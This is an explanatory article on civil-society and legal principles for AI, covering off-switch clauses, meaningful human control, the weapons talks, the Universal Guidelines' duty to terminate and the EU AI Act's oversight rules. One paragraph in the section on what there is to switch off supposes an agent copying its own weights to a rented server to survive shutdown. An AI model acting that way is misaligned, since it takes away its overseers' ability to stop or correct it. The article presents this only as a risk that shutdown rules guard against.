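# Civil-society principles for AI development: human oversight, transparency and kill switches

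## Civil-society principles and their main terms

Civil-society principles for artificial intelligence are short public texts in which advocacy groups, trade unions, religious bodies and scholars set out how companies and governments should build and use AI. The texts have appeared since the 2010s and have no legal force. These groups often demand that people be able to oversee AI systems, that outsiders be able to find out how the systems work and why they fail, and that somebody be able to turn the systems off.

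*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a one-sentence clause on off-switches, under which powerful systems "must have mechanisms that allow human operators to promptly shut them down." The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, listed faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive advocacy groups among the organisations behind the declaration.

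A company that wanted to comply would have to decide whether its model counts as powerful, since the clause sets no threshold, and how many minutes or hours "promptly" allows. Deciding what to shut down would also be difficult, because the same model may be answering millions of people through a website, working inside other firms' software and running unattended on the company's own research. Stopping one of these uses leaves the others running. If a hospital has come to depend on the model, stopping it also does harm.

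### Principle, pledge, framework, law

"Civil society" usually means organised groups outside both government and business. CIVICUS, a global alliance of such groups, describes organisations, coalitions and individual activists who campaign for stronger rules on AI and for ways to hold developers to account. The boundaries of the category are unclear. The *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, kept by the Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, lists the German trade union confederation DGB under civil society, which few would dispute. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, among its civil-society reviewers. It is more helpful here to use "civil-society coalition" strictly, for a group of non-governmental, non-commercial bodies that issues a common text.

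The principles such a coalition writes are demands addressed mainly to others. The DGB, for example, cannot switch off anybody's model and can only argue that someone should be able to. A company that publishes AI guidelines makes a pledge about its own conduct, so AlgorithmWatch lists Deutsche Telekom's guidelines as a "voluntary commitment" and the DGB's paper as a "recommendation". The company controls its systems and can therefore keep its pledge, but it can also rewrite the pledge, and nobody outside can enforce it. This is called self-regulation, in which companies write rules for themselves and enforce those rules on themselves.

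It is hard to measure how far practice lags behind such policies. Thomson Reuters published figures from a study by its foundation and UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. The study used public information about nearly 3,000 companies in 11 sectors, and found that about 72% conducted no assessment of their AI's impact. Some of those companies may assess their systems without disclosing it, and a sample this broad is of little use for judging the few firms that build the most capable models.

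Governments issue non-binding texts too. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 documents from international and European bodies and explains why most of them create no legal duties. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its recommendation on AI in 2019. Its 38 members and eight other states signed, promising only their best efforts. The G20 group of large economies based its own text on the OECD's. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, backed by 193 countries, is also non-binding. All these frameworks are addressed to governments, so even a state that took its promise seriously would have to pass a law before companies had any legal duties.

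Because the European Union's AI Act is an EU regulation, it applies without further national legislation, covers private companies as well as states, and lets individuals rely on it in ordinary courts. A treaty, by contrast, can take years to become binding. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU and 18 countries have signed it, but as Golpayegani and colleagues note, none had ratified it by March 2026, and it will not bind anyone until enough of them do.

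### Oversight, transparency and the off-switch

Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, correct, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. A bank might have a loan officer review every application that its software rejects. If the officer has ten seconds per case, no access to the software's reasons and a manager who discourages reversals, the oversight is only nominal. Campaigners therefore often ask for meaningful human control, which also requires real authority, information and time to act. The Pro-Human signatories make the same distinction when they ask that people have both "authority and capacity" to override a system.

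Transparency is a looser term that covers three kinds of disclosure. One is an explanation of how a system reaches its results, such as why an applicant was rejected. With today's large models, this is difficult even for the developer to provide, because each answer results from an enormous number of small calculations that nobody wrote by hand.

Another kind of disclosure concerns how a developer manages risk. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes an OECD scheme, launched in February 2025, under which organisations publish reports on their AI governance and risk management in line with a G7 code of conduct. A company could complete such a report without explaining any of its model's outputs.

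Transparency can also mean explaining why something went wrong. If a system causes harm, the Pro-Human signatories want people to be able to find out why and who is responsible. In practice, this requires the operator to have kept records from before the accident.

Three kinds of transparency affect shutdown. An operator who cannot see what a system is doing will not know when to stop it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has tested its kill switch if they never see its risk procedures, and nobody can tell whether the switch worked in a failure without records of that failure.

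An off-switch is the technical ability of whoever runs an AI system to stop it promptly. Politicians and journalists tend to call it a "kill switch". A shutdown order is a legal command, usually from a government, to use the off-switch. A company may have a working off-switch that no authority has the power to make it use, or a government may order a shutdown that the company can't carry out because copies of the model are running on machines it doesn't control.

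### What there is to switch off

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It begins as a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, most of them random. The developer feeds it text, computer code and images and has it predict missing or following pieces. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. Thousands of specialised chips in data centres repeat this process for weeks or months. In later rounds, the developer rewards answers that people prefer or solutions that pass a test.

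Training a model produces numbers called weights, which are stored in files. Anyone with a copy of these files and enough chips can run the model.

The company offers the model to the public by loading its weights onto many servers. Each request goes to one group of machines, which computes a reply. The weights normally stay the same while the model handles requests, and a model that receives no requests does nothing. An agent is a model run in a loop. A surrounding program passes the model's output to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, then returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step. The loop sometimes runs for hours.

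"Switching off" could therefore refer to at least six different acts.

| What stops | What the operator does | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation or agent task | Ends the program that runs it | All other tasks, and anything the agent has already started on another computer |
| An agent's access to the outside | Cancels its passwords, accounts and network connection | The agent itself, cut off from its tools |
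| A model's public service | Refuses requests at the servers | Use inside the company, and copies that partner firms host |
| A training run | Halts the chips | Versions of the model saved along the way |
| The weights | Deletes the files | Any copy that somebody else holds |
| A data centre | Cuts the power | The same model in other data centres |

The acts lower in the table are more drastic than those above, but not always more effective. Cutting the power to a building also cuts off every unrelated customer in it, and may not stop the model. Deleting the weights destroys a product that may have been very expensive to build, and achieves little if somebody has stolen a copy. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer loses the ability to shut it down on the day of release. Each person who downloads the model can stop only their own copy.

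The discussion so far assumes a system that stops when its operator stops it. Part of the worry behind shutdown clauses is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. For example, an agent that had copied its weights to a rented server would survive the deletion of the originals. This is presumably why the Pro-Human text supplements its off-switch clause with a ban on designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. Its signatories also want to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

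### Five questions for a shutdown clause

The word "shutdown" leaves so much open that clauses which look alike can require quite different things. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Who must be able to stop the system? It could be the developer, a business that has built the model into its own product, or the cloud company that owns the servers. Each can reach different parts of the table above.
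2. Who may order it? If only the operator decides, the clause is about engineering. Once a minister, regulator or court can give the command, it is also about state power, with all the usual questions about appeal and abuse.
3. What event triggers it? A clause might wait for actual deaths, or for evidence that a model has evaded its operators, or for nothing more than an official's judgement that danger is near.
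4. What exactly has to stop? A duty to end one agent's task costs little. A duty to halt all training and delete the weights could finish a company.
5. How does anyone check? An operator can test a switch in a drill, an outside auditor can watch the drill, or the public can take the company's word for it.

The Pro-Human clause leaves most of these questions unanswered. It requires operators to hold the switch, but it gives nobody the right to order its use and names no event that triggers it. "Systems" could mean anything from a single agent to every copy of a model. The nearest provision for checking is a separate clause that calls for independent oversight, but only of highly autonomous systems whose controllability is in doubt. These gaps are not very surprising, since trade unions and conservative broadcasters both had to be able to sign the sentence. A legislator who copies it into a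 bill has to supply the missing details.

### How often the early texts asked for human control

The best-known count of what AI principles contain is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, collected 84 documents by searching existing lists, Google results and the references in each text, until April 2019. Two of them then coded the content independently. Private companies had written 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. Non-profit organisations had written seven and a federation of unions one, so civil society in the strict sense accounted for about a tenth of the total. The search covered five European languages, and no African or South American country appeared as an issuer in its own right.

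Eleven principles emerged from the 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Human control is not one of the eleven, and the nearest principle, freedom and autonomy, appeared in 34 documents and dealt largely with consent, choice and self-determination. Oversight appears in the detailed findings as a means to other goals, such as transparency or preventing harm.

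Agreement on transparency was also weaker than 73 out of 84 suggests. Some issuers wanted disclosure of source code, others of how a system uses data, what its limits are or who is responsible for it. Proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from companies. Companies also wrote markedly less about discrimination than about fairness and bias, and tended to stress benefits to customers, while public bodies gave particular weight to jobs. The sample included few non-profit texts, so these comparisons show only rough patterns. Still, the split over audits is revealing, because an audit lets outsiders examine a system, while a technical fix leaves the matter to the company.

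*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a survey by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gives human control far more prominence. It groups the contents of 36 prominent documents from governments, companies, civil society and others under eight themes. One theme is human control of technology, which 69% of the documents touched on. The difference between the two surveys probably comes more from how they categorized the material than from the documents themselves. Fjeld's team gave human control its own heading, while Jobin and colleagues spread similar material over several others. The Harvard theme was chiefly about keeping important decisions open to human review, and neither survey counts shutdown separately.

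Later work only partly updates these figures. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics* covers 200 guidelines from 46 countries, published between 2014 and 2022. Transparency is again the most common principle, appearing in 82.5% of the guidelines, close to the 87% in the Zurich sample. Labour rights appear in 19.5% and children's rights in 6%, though later coalitions would put both near the centre of their demands. Golpayegani and colleagues cover documents up to August 2025, but only from intergovernmental and European bodies, and eight of the 13 come from the EU. Neither sample includes the civil-society texts written since 2022, so the only way to find out how often those texts include a demand for an off-switch is to read them.

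## The first texts, 2013 to 2018

The demand that people keep control of autonomous machines entered policy through the debate over autonomous weapons. In November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on weapons that could choose and attack targets by themselves. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. The campaign called for a treaty and matching national laws to ban developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons before any army fielded them.

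### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a small British disarmament group that belonged to the Campaign, published a paper on UK policy the same month. British ministers had said that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 answered that the promise meant little until ministers explained what they meant by control, and asked them to commit to "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful", because a commander could release a weapon over a province for a week, and so control it in some sense, without controlling each attack it makes.

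In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control". They wrote that almost everyone rejects a machine that applies force with no human control, but that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control either. They concluded that meaningful control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, the chance to act in time, and somebody who answers for the result. An off-switch gives the user a way to act in time but doesn't meet the other requirements.

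Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define "meaningful human control" precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an act when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned each of these two requirements into a condition on machines.

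Under the condition they called tracking, a system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose an officer wants to attack only armed fighters. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a Korean magazine article on the UN weapons talks, describes how a system trained to spot fighters with rifles might learn to spot people holding something long and thin. It could then attack a civilian carrying an umbrella or walking on crutches. Such a weapon fails the tracking condition even if the officer approved the attack, because it responds to the shape of an object and the officer meant to target people who were fighting.

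The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person among the designers or users to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A manager who is legally responsible but knows nothing about the machine does not satisfy this condition, and neither does an untrained operator.

On this account, a well-designed system could be under meaningful human control with nobody at the screen, while an operator with a working off-switch could lack such control because he doesn't understand what he is watching. The theory is more useful for explaining a failure than for certifying a system in advance, because a designer, a commander and a government may have different reasons, and there is no agreed way to measure how closely a trained model follows any of them. Campaigners still link understanding to responsibility.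 In Geneva in March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told delegates that accountability depends on meaningful human control, and that users' functional understanding of a weapon is a key part of that control.

### The weapons talks up to November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. In 2023 the members told an expert group to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair circulated successive drafts. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already a sufficient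 basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held this position, and Stop Killer Robots counted 66 CCW members among them.

The drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a looser wording than Article 36 had proposed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the question of whether a person could exercise this control indirectly, before the weapon selects its target. According to Hankyoreh 21, Pakistan defined the two terms in September 2025. Judgement meant deciding whether a target is lawful, whether harm to civilians would be excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control meant the power to act on those decisions, including the ability to halt an attack already under way, which is an off-switch or something very close to one.

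Much of the detail disappeared in the last week of drafting. Hankyoreh 21 compared the chair's draft of June 2026 with the report that the experts adopted on 4 September. The experts had removed a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what autonomous weapons do. They had also removed a limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out autonomously, and a rule that it may not substantially change its targets or mission settings without human approval. "Human judgement and control" had become "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan opposed the new order because it could allow a machine to do the controlling. Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

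The sharpest dispute concerned a clause that prohibited using a weapon when nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. Israel's delegates argued that the law requires a reasonable estimate of harm from the information available before an attack, but not foresight of the weapon's effects. The United States called the clause redundant. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and merely restated existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, agreed with Austria. In August it had described the clause as putting the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice (ICRC 2026). Israel has a point that commanders are judged on what they could know. But a commander can hardly make a reasonable estimate about a weapon whose behaviour nobody can anticipate, so the clause seems to have added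 little to what the law already implies.

The experts did agree to describe the weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari warns that this wording could cover a shifting network of sensors, analytical software and weapons whose components nobody can specify in advance. Anyone who had to switch off such a weapon would face the same uncertainty about which components belong to it. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the report a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress made.

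Those negotiations did not follow. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding treaty, but ThePrint reported that by March the Dutch chair already expected states to miss it. The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November, and Løvold (2026) describes its last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority had earlier backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the morning of Saturday 21 November, the proposal had been weakened to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without saying whether it would be legally binding. Russia still objected. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

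The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop its instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law adequate. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted it and again asked for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Treaty supporters still use that phrase, which Article 36 proposed in 2013, but no weapons treaty contains it.

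### Asilomar, January 2017

While the Campaign wanted to restrain armies from outside, the Future of Life Institute began with the people building AI. In January 2017 it invited researchers and company executives to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to find out what they could agree on. Gizmodo noted at the time that no formal safety regulations or standards bound AI research.

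Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were written. The organisers read existing reports on the benefits and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of proposals and merged those that overlapped. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups reviewed it, adding new principles and sometimes writing several competing versions of one. The organisers then surveyed participants a final time on every version and kept only those that at least 90% supported.

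The conference produced 23 principles. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* puts attendance at more than 100, so a dozen or so people could have blocked any principle. This required broad agreement among attendees, but it didn't measure the views of people who weren't invited. It also favored general wording, because a precise duty gives more people something to object to.

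The principles have since collected 5,720 signatures, from 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. The signatories include Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Guruduth Banavar, a vice-president at IBM Research. A signature did not always mean full agreement. The computer scientist Dan Weld, commenting for the Future of Life Institute, accepted the principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but it bothered him because he read it as hinting that superhuman AI was close. He thought job losses and terrorist misuse were far more pressing. By contrast, Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, took the same principle as a reason for the field to prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers do.

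The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) includes a one-sentence principle called "Human Control", which states that people "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in pursuit of objectives that people have chosen. The principle concerns the choice made before a system starts work. A bank that decides to let software handle all its loans would satisfy it, even if no one could interrupt the software afterwards. None of the 23 principles mentions stopping or shutting down a system.

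The principle closest to requiring a kill switch covers recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version does the same again. Systems designed to do this, or to copy themselves, in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The drafters evidently thought the danger serious, because they used "must" in only three principles, including this one, and "should" in most of the others. However, they did not propose banning such systems, and they did not define "strict" or "control measures". An off-switch might be one of those measures, or a developer might decide that a locked laboratory is enough.

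The Asilomar principles call for transparency in only two situations. If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. The Pro-Human signatories adopted this sentence almost unchanged in 2026. And any autonomous system involved in judicial decisions should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can check. Within weeks, Hibbard (2017) objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that this was "much too narrow". He pointed out that the drafters themselves foresaw AI that would change life on Earth, and that many actions of such systems would be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. He argued that the public would need to know the purpose and methods of advanced systems in general. His objection is strong because a rule that applies only after visible harm misses any harm that nobody notices.

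### The Universal Guidelines, October 2018

Privacy campaigners proposed a broader right to explanation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington group, founded The Public Voice coalition in 1996 to give the public a say in decisions about the internet. On 23 October 2018 the coalition presented its guidelines for AI in Brussels, where the world's data protection commissioners were meeting. EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018) reported that more than 150 experts and 40 organisations had endorsed them in advance. Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, endorsed them at the launch.

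The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) consists of two rights, eight obligations and two prohibitions. Individuals have a right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them and a right to have a person make the final decision. Institutions must tell the public who is responsible for a system, avoid unfair bias, evaluate a system before deploying it and answer for its decisions. They must ensure that those decisions are accurate, reliable and valid, and that the data behind them is sound and of known origin. They must also protect systems from attack, control the risks of systems that direct physical devices, and terminate any system that has escaped human control. The guidelines prohibit secret profiling by any institution and general-purpose scoring of citizens by national governments.

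The right to transparency covers "the factors, the logic, and techniques that produced the outcome". Someone refused a mortgage could ask which facts counted, how the software combined them and what kind of software it was. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) traces this right to privacy laws, including the US Privacy Act and the EU's data protection regulation, and emphasizes decisions that go against a person. The memorandum acknowledges that an individual may not be able to interpret the explanation, but says that an explanation must be possible. Today's large models would have difficulty meeting that condition, because even their developers struggle to explain their answers.

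The right to human determination entitles everyone to "a final determination made by a person", but it is weaker than that wording suggests. The memorandum gives the example of a self-driving car, where a person could not step in before the machine decides. For such systems, the drafters explain, the right means that a person must assess the outcome when the automation fails. That assessment may help to establish who was at fault, but it comes too late to protect anyone the car has hit. In a benefits office or a bank, where hours or days pass between a recommendation and its effects, the right could still mean that an official decides first. The drafters left institutions to work out which reading applies to them.

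The memorandum names the Asilomar principles among its sources, but the two documents address different people. At Asilomar, executives and researchers voted on a text about the goals of research, the conduct of "teams developing AI systems" and the responsibilities of "designers and builders". The text mentions lawmakers mainly as partners in a "constructive and healthy exchange". The Public Voice wrote for institutions, which it defined as the public and private bodies that develop and deploy AI, and it wanted governments to adopt its clauses in national law and international agreements. It also addressed more immediate concerns, such as jobs, housing, credit and prison sentences. It is a little surprising that the privacy campaigners included an instruction to end a system that slips out of control, while the Asilomar group, which worried about superintelligence, did not. Such a clause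 might have struggled to win support from 90% of the Asilomar participants, who included people from the companies it would affect.

### The obligation to terminate

The last of the twelve clauses puts an institution that has established an AI system under an "affirmative obligation" to terminate it "if human control of the system is no longer possible", which means the institution must act without waiting for an instruction. The memorandum calls the clause "the ultimate statement of accountability" and justifies it on the grounds that AI systems must remain within human control.

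Taken literally, the clause imposes a duty that no institution could carry out, because terminating a system is itself a way of controlling it. If the institution can still terminate the system, some human control remains and the duty does not apply. The clause makes sense only if "control" means the ability to direct what the system does, not the ability to stop it. An institution that could no longer direct its system would then have to stop it while it still could.

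Other versions of the sentence largely avoid the problem by setting an earlier trigger. The Public Voice's draft of 9 October 2018 required termination if the institution "will lose control of the system", so a forecast of losing control was enough. In its German translation, *Allgemeine Richtlinien für die künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), the duty begins when control is no longer guaranteed (*gewährleistet*). If a hospital's diagnostic software behaved unpredictably but staff could still overrule it, the hospital might have to shut it down under the German text but could keep it running under the English one. The earlier trigger is more useful to an engineer because it leaves time to act. But control of a complicated system is rarely guaranteed, so a strict reading of the German might require terminating a lot of ordinary software.

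The clause has further gaps when checked against the five questions for a shutdown clause. It makes whoever "established" a system responsible for stopping it, which could mean the company that trained the model or the hospital that installed it. In 2018 these were often the same organisation, or the customer had its own copy of the software. Today a hospital that uses a frontier model over the internet can close its account but cannot stop the model, and the supplier may not know about a problem at the hospital. The clause also creates a duty to terminate a system but no duty to prepare for doing so, so an institution could run a system for years without an off-switch and find out only when it needed one.

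The clause gives nobody outside the institution the power to order a termination. The people who run the system decide whether they have lost control of it, and they have a strong commercial reason to decide that they haven't. The clause also leaves unclear what must end. "Terminate" suggests something more final than a pause, but it might mean closing a service, deleting the model weights or withdrawing every copy from customers. The clause makes no provision for restarting a system after a repair, or for people who depend on it in the meantime.

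The rest of the document helps only with the question of checking. It requires that the public know which institution is responsible for a system, so people at least know where to complain. The memorandum also requires assessment both before and during deployment, and an honest assessment should detect a loss of control. However, the institution does the assessing itself, and the memorandum does not ask for a drill, an outside audit or a report to a regulator.

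### The problem of enforcement

No court could apply the Asilomar or Brussels texts, so a company could sign them and carry on as before. Kanteron Systems, for instance, announced its support in *Kanteron endorses the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), but the endorsement gave its customers no new right against it. More broadly, Lane (2022) noted in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that many AI initiatives dealt with ethics rather than human rights, and that even human rights law left it unclear how far private businesses' responsibility extends and how they could be held to account.

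EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* reports that Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's president, said at the launch that he hoped to see the recommendations in ethical standards and in law. Three days later, EPIC (2018) submitted all twelve clauses to the US National Science Foundation, which was collecting comments on a national plan for AI research. CSISAC, which represents civil society at the OECD, had already decided to make the guidelines its main reference on AI, and its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) announced that it would propose them as a source for the OECD's own policy.

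The OECD's recommendation of May 2019 resembles the guidelines in places. It calls for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", an unusual phrase that matches the coalition's second right. But it contained no obligation to terminate systems. The OECD added something similar only in 2024, when it revised the recommendation so that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. Many other groups were advising the OECD, so the resemblance does not prove that the coalition was responsible. The 2024 trigger is better than the one from Brussels because it applies while people can still act.

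Rotenberg later helped draft the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Future of Life Institute also turned towards legislation, although the Asilomar principles had relied on the goodwill of their signatories. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a 2018 resolution that imposed no duties. In February 2026 Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that people's safety and basic rights must not depend on a company's internal policy, and called on lawmakers to write red lines into law. The European Union's AI Act had already made human oversight of some AI systems a legal duty.

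## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed on 21 April 2021, already required that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk AI systems. European rights groups therefore had little reason to campaign for an off-switch. They concentrated on what they thought the draft lacked: firm prohibitions, public disclosure and a way for affected people to complain.

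### The rights groups' demands

On 30 November 2021 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, launched a joint statement to the European Parliament and the EU's governments. Ten organisations drafted it, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum and PICUM, which works for undocumented migrants. The number of signatories is 114 in the text, but *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), also from EDRi, gives it as EDRi and 119 others. They included Human Rights Watch, a British union of app drivers and couriers, Germany's Chaos Computer Club, a group of asylum seekers in Ireland and the Future of Life Institute, which had held its Asilomar conference nearly five years earlier.

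The statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), sets out nine goals, most of them with amendments to particular articles of the draft. This made it much more useful to legislators than the Asilomar or Brussels principles. The longest list of amendments concerned prohibitions. The Commission wanted to restrict police use of live remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces). The signatories wanted to ban it for everyone, whether live or on recordings. They also wanted to ban emotion recognition, crime prediction, and the profiling of migrants in ways that restrict the right to asylum.

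The signatories objected that the planned EU database would show which high-risk systems companies sold but not who used them. They wanted every user to register each deployment and the results of a fundamental rights impact assessment, which examines whom the system might harm and how. They also asked for a right to an explanation, a right to a remedy in court, and a procedure for public-interest groups to trigger an investigation. They pointed out that the Commission expected each country to need only 1 to 25 full-time staff for supervision.

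None of the nine goals concerns human oversight, probably because the draft already provided for it. The statement therefore contains no request for evidence that oversight would work, and the main dispute was later over whether it would.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The coalition had published its assessment of the Act in April in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024).

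| Demand in 2021 | Result in the final Act |
|---|---|
| Ban remote biometric identification for everyone | Partial ban on live use by police; no ban on use with recordings |
| Ban emotion recognition | Ban at work and in education; police and migration authorities may use it |
| Impact assessments before deployment | Included, but with no duty to consult affected people or to prevent the harms identified |
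| Public registration of each deployment | Duty for public authorities only; police and migration entries stay out of public view |
| Explanation and redress | Individual rights to an explanation and to complain, but no separate chapter on the rights of affected people |
| Accessibility for disabled people in all systems | Duty for high-risk systems only |
| The same rules for systems that EU companies export | Refused |

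The coalition also objected that public-interest groups had gained no right to lodge complaints. This seems too pessimistic, because the Act lets any natural or legal person with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authorities. However, the signatories had wanted the authorities to have a duty to investigate complaints, and the Act does not impose one.

The final Act was weaker than the draft on one point. The Commission had proposed that every system on its high-risk list follow the high-risk rules, but legislators allowed companies to decide for themselves that a listed system poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. According to the coalition, this change followed heavy lobbying by industry. A company that wrongly exempts its product escapes the oversight rules entirely, so the exemption may matter more than the exact wording of those rules.

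### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, public benefits, policing and migration. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A frontier model on its own falls under a different chapter, but Article 14 becomes relevant when someone builds the model into a high-risk system, such as a tool for sorting benefit claims.

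*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use", so it does not cover training. Providers can build safeguards into the product, such as a warning light, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having staff check every tenth case, or do both. The safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

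The system must enable the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In any particular situation, they must be free to ignore the system or to override or reverse its output. Finally, they must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

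Legislators sensibly added the "safe state" requirement during the negotiations. A surgical robot that freezes in the middle of a cut has not stopped safely. For software that sorts benefit claims, a safe state might mean sending claims to human staff while continuing payments already under way. Agents are harder to stop safely because they may have sent emails or changed records before anyone presses the stop button. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the usual models of oversight assume a system that classifies something and hands the result to a person.

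Article 14 covers more of the five questions for a shutdown clause than the declarations do. The deployer's overseer must be able to stop the system, and needs no particular event to justify doing so. This stops only the deployer's own use of the product, while other customers' use and the underlying model continue. Regulators have separate powers to restrict a system or withdraw it from the market, but these fall well short of an emergency order to shut down a frontier model, such as the one proposed in the US Congress. Checking is the weakest part because, among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can require an assessment by an outside body, so most providers check for themselves that the stop function works.

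For remote biometric identification, the Act also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This check helps more when the two people judge independently. For example, if each would accept 60% of false matches, both would accept 36% of them if their errors were unrelated, but close to 60% if both deferred to the same similarity score.

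The final text also lets EU or national law waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. This exception, which was not in the Commission's draft, covers the authorities most likely to use the technology and the people a mistake could harm most.

### A rejected job application

Suppose a software firm releases a program in 2028 that ranks job applications. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and ranking applicants involves profiling them, so the firm can't declare that the program poses no significant risk. The firm identifies a risk that the program will mark people down for career gaps. It designs a screen that shows the main reasons for each score, lets the recruiter reorder the list, and has a button that stops the ranking and leaves the applications in a plain queue. It also advises employers to read some low-ranked applications without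 looking at the scores. The firm then assesses its own compliance and registers the program in the EU database.

A logistics company buys the program. As the deployer, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Because it is an ordinary private employer, it does not have to register its use of the program or carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

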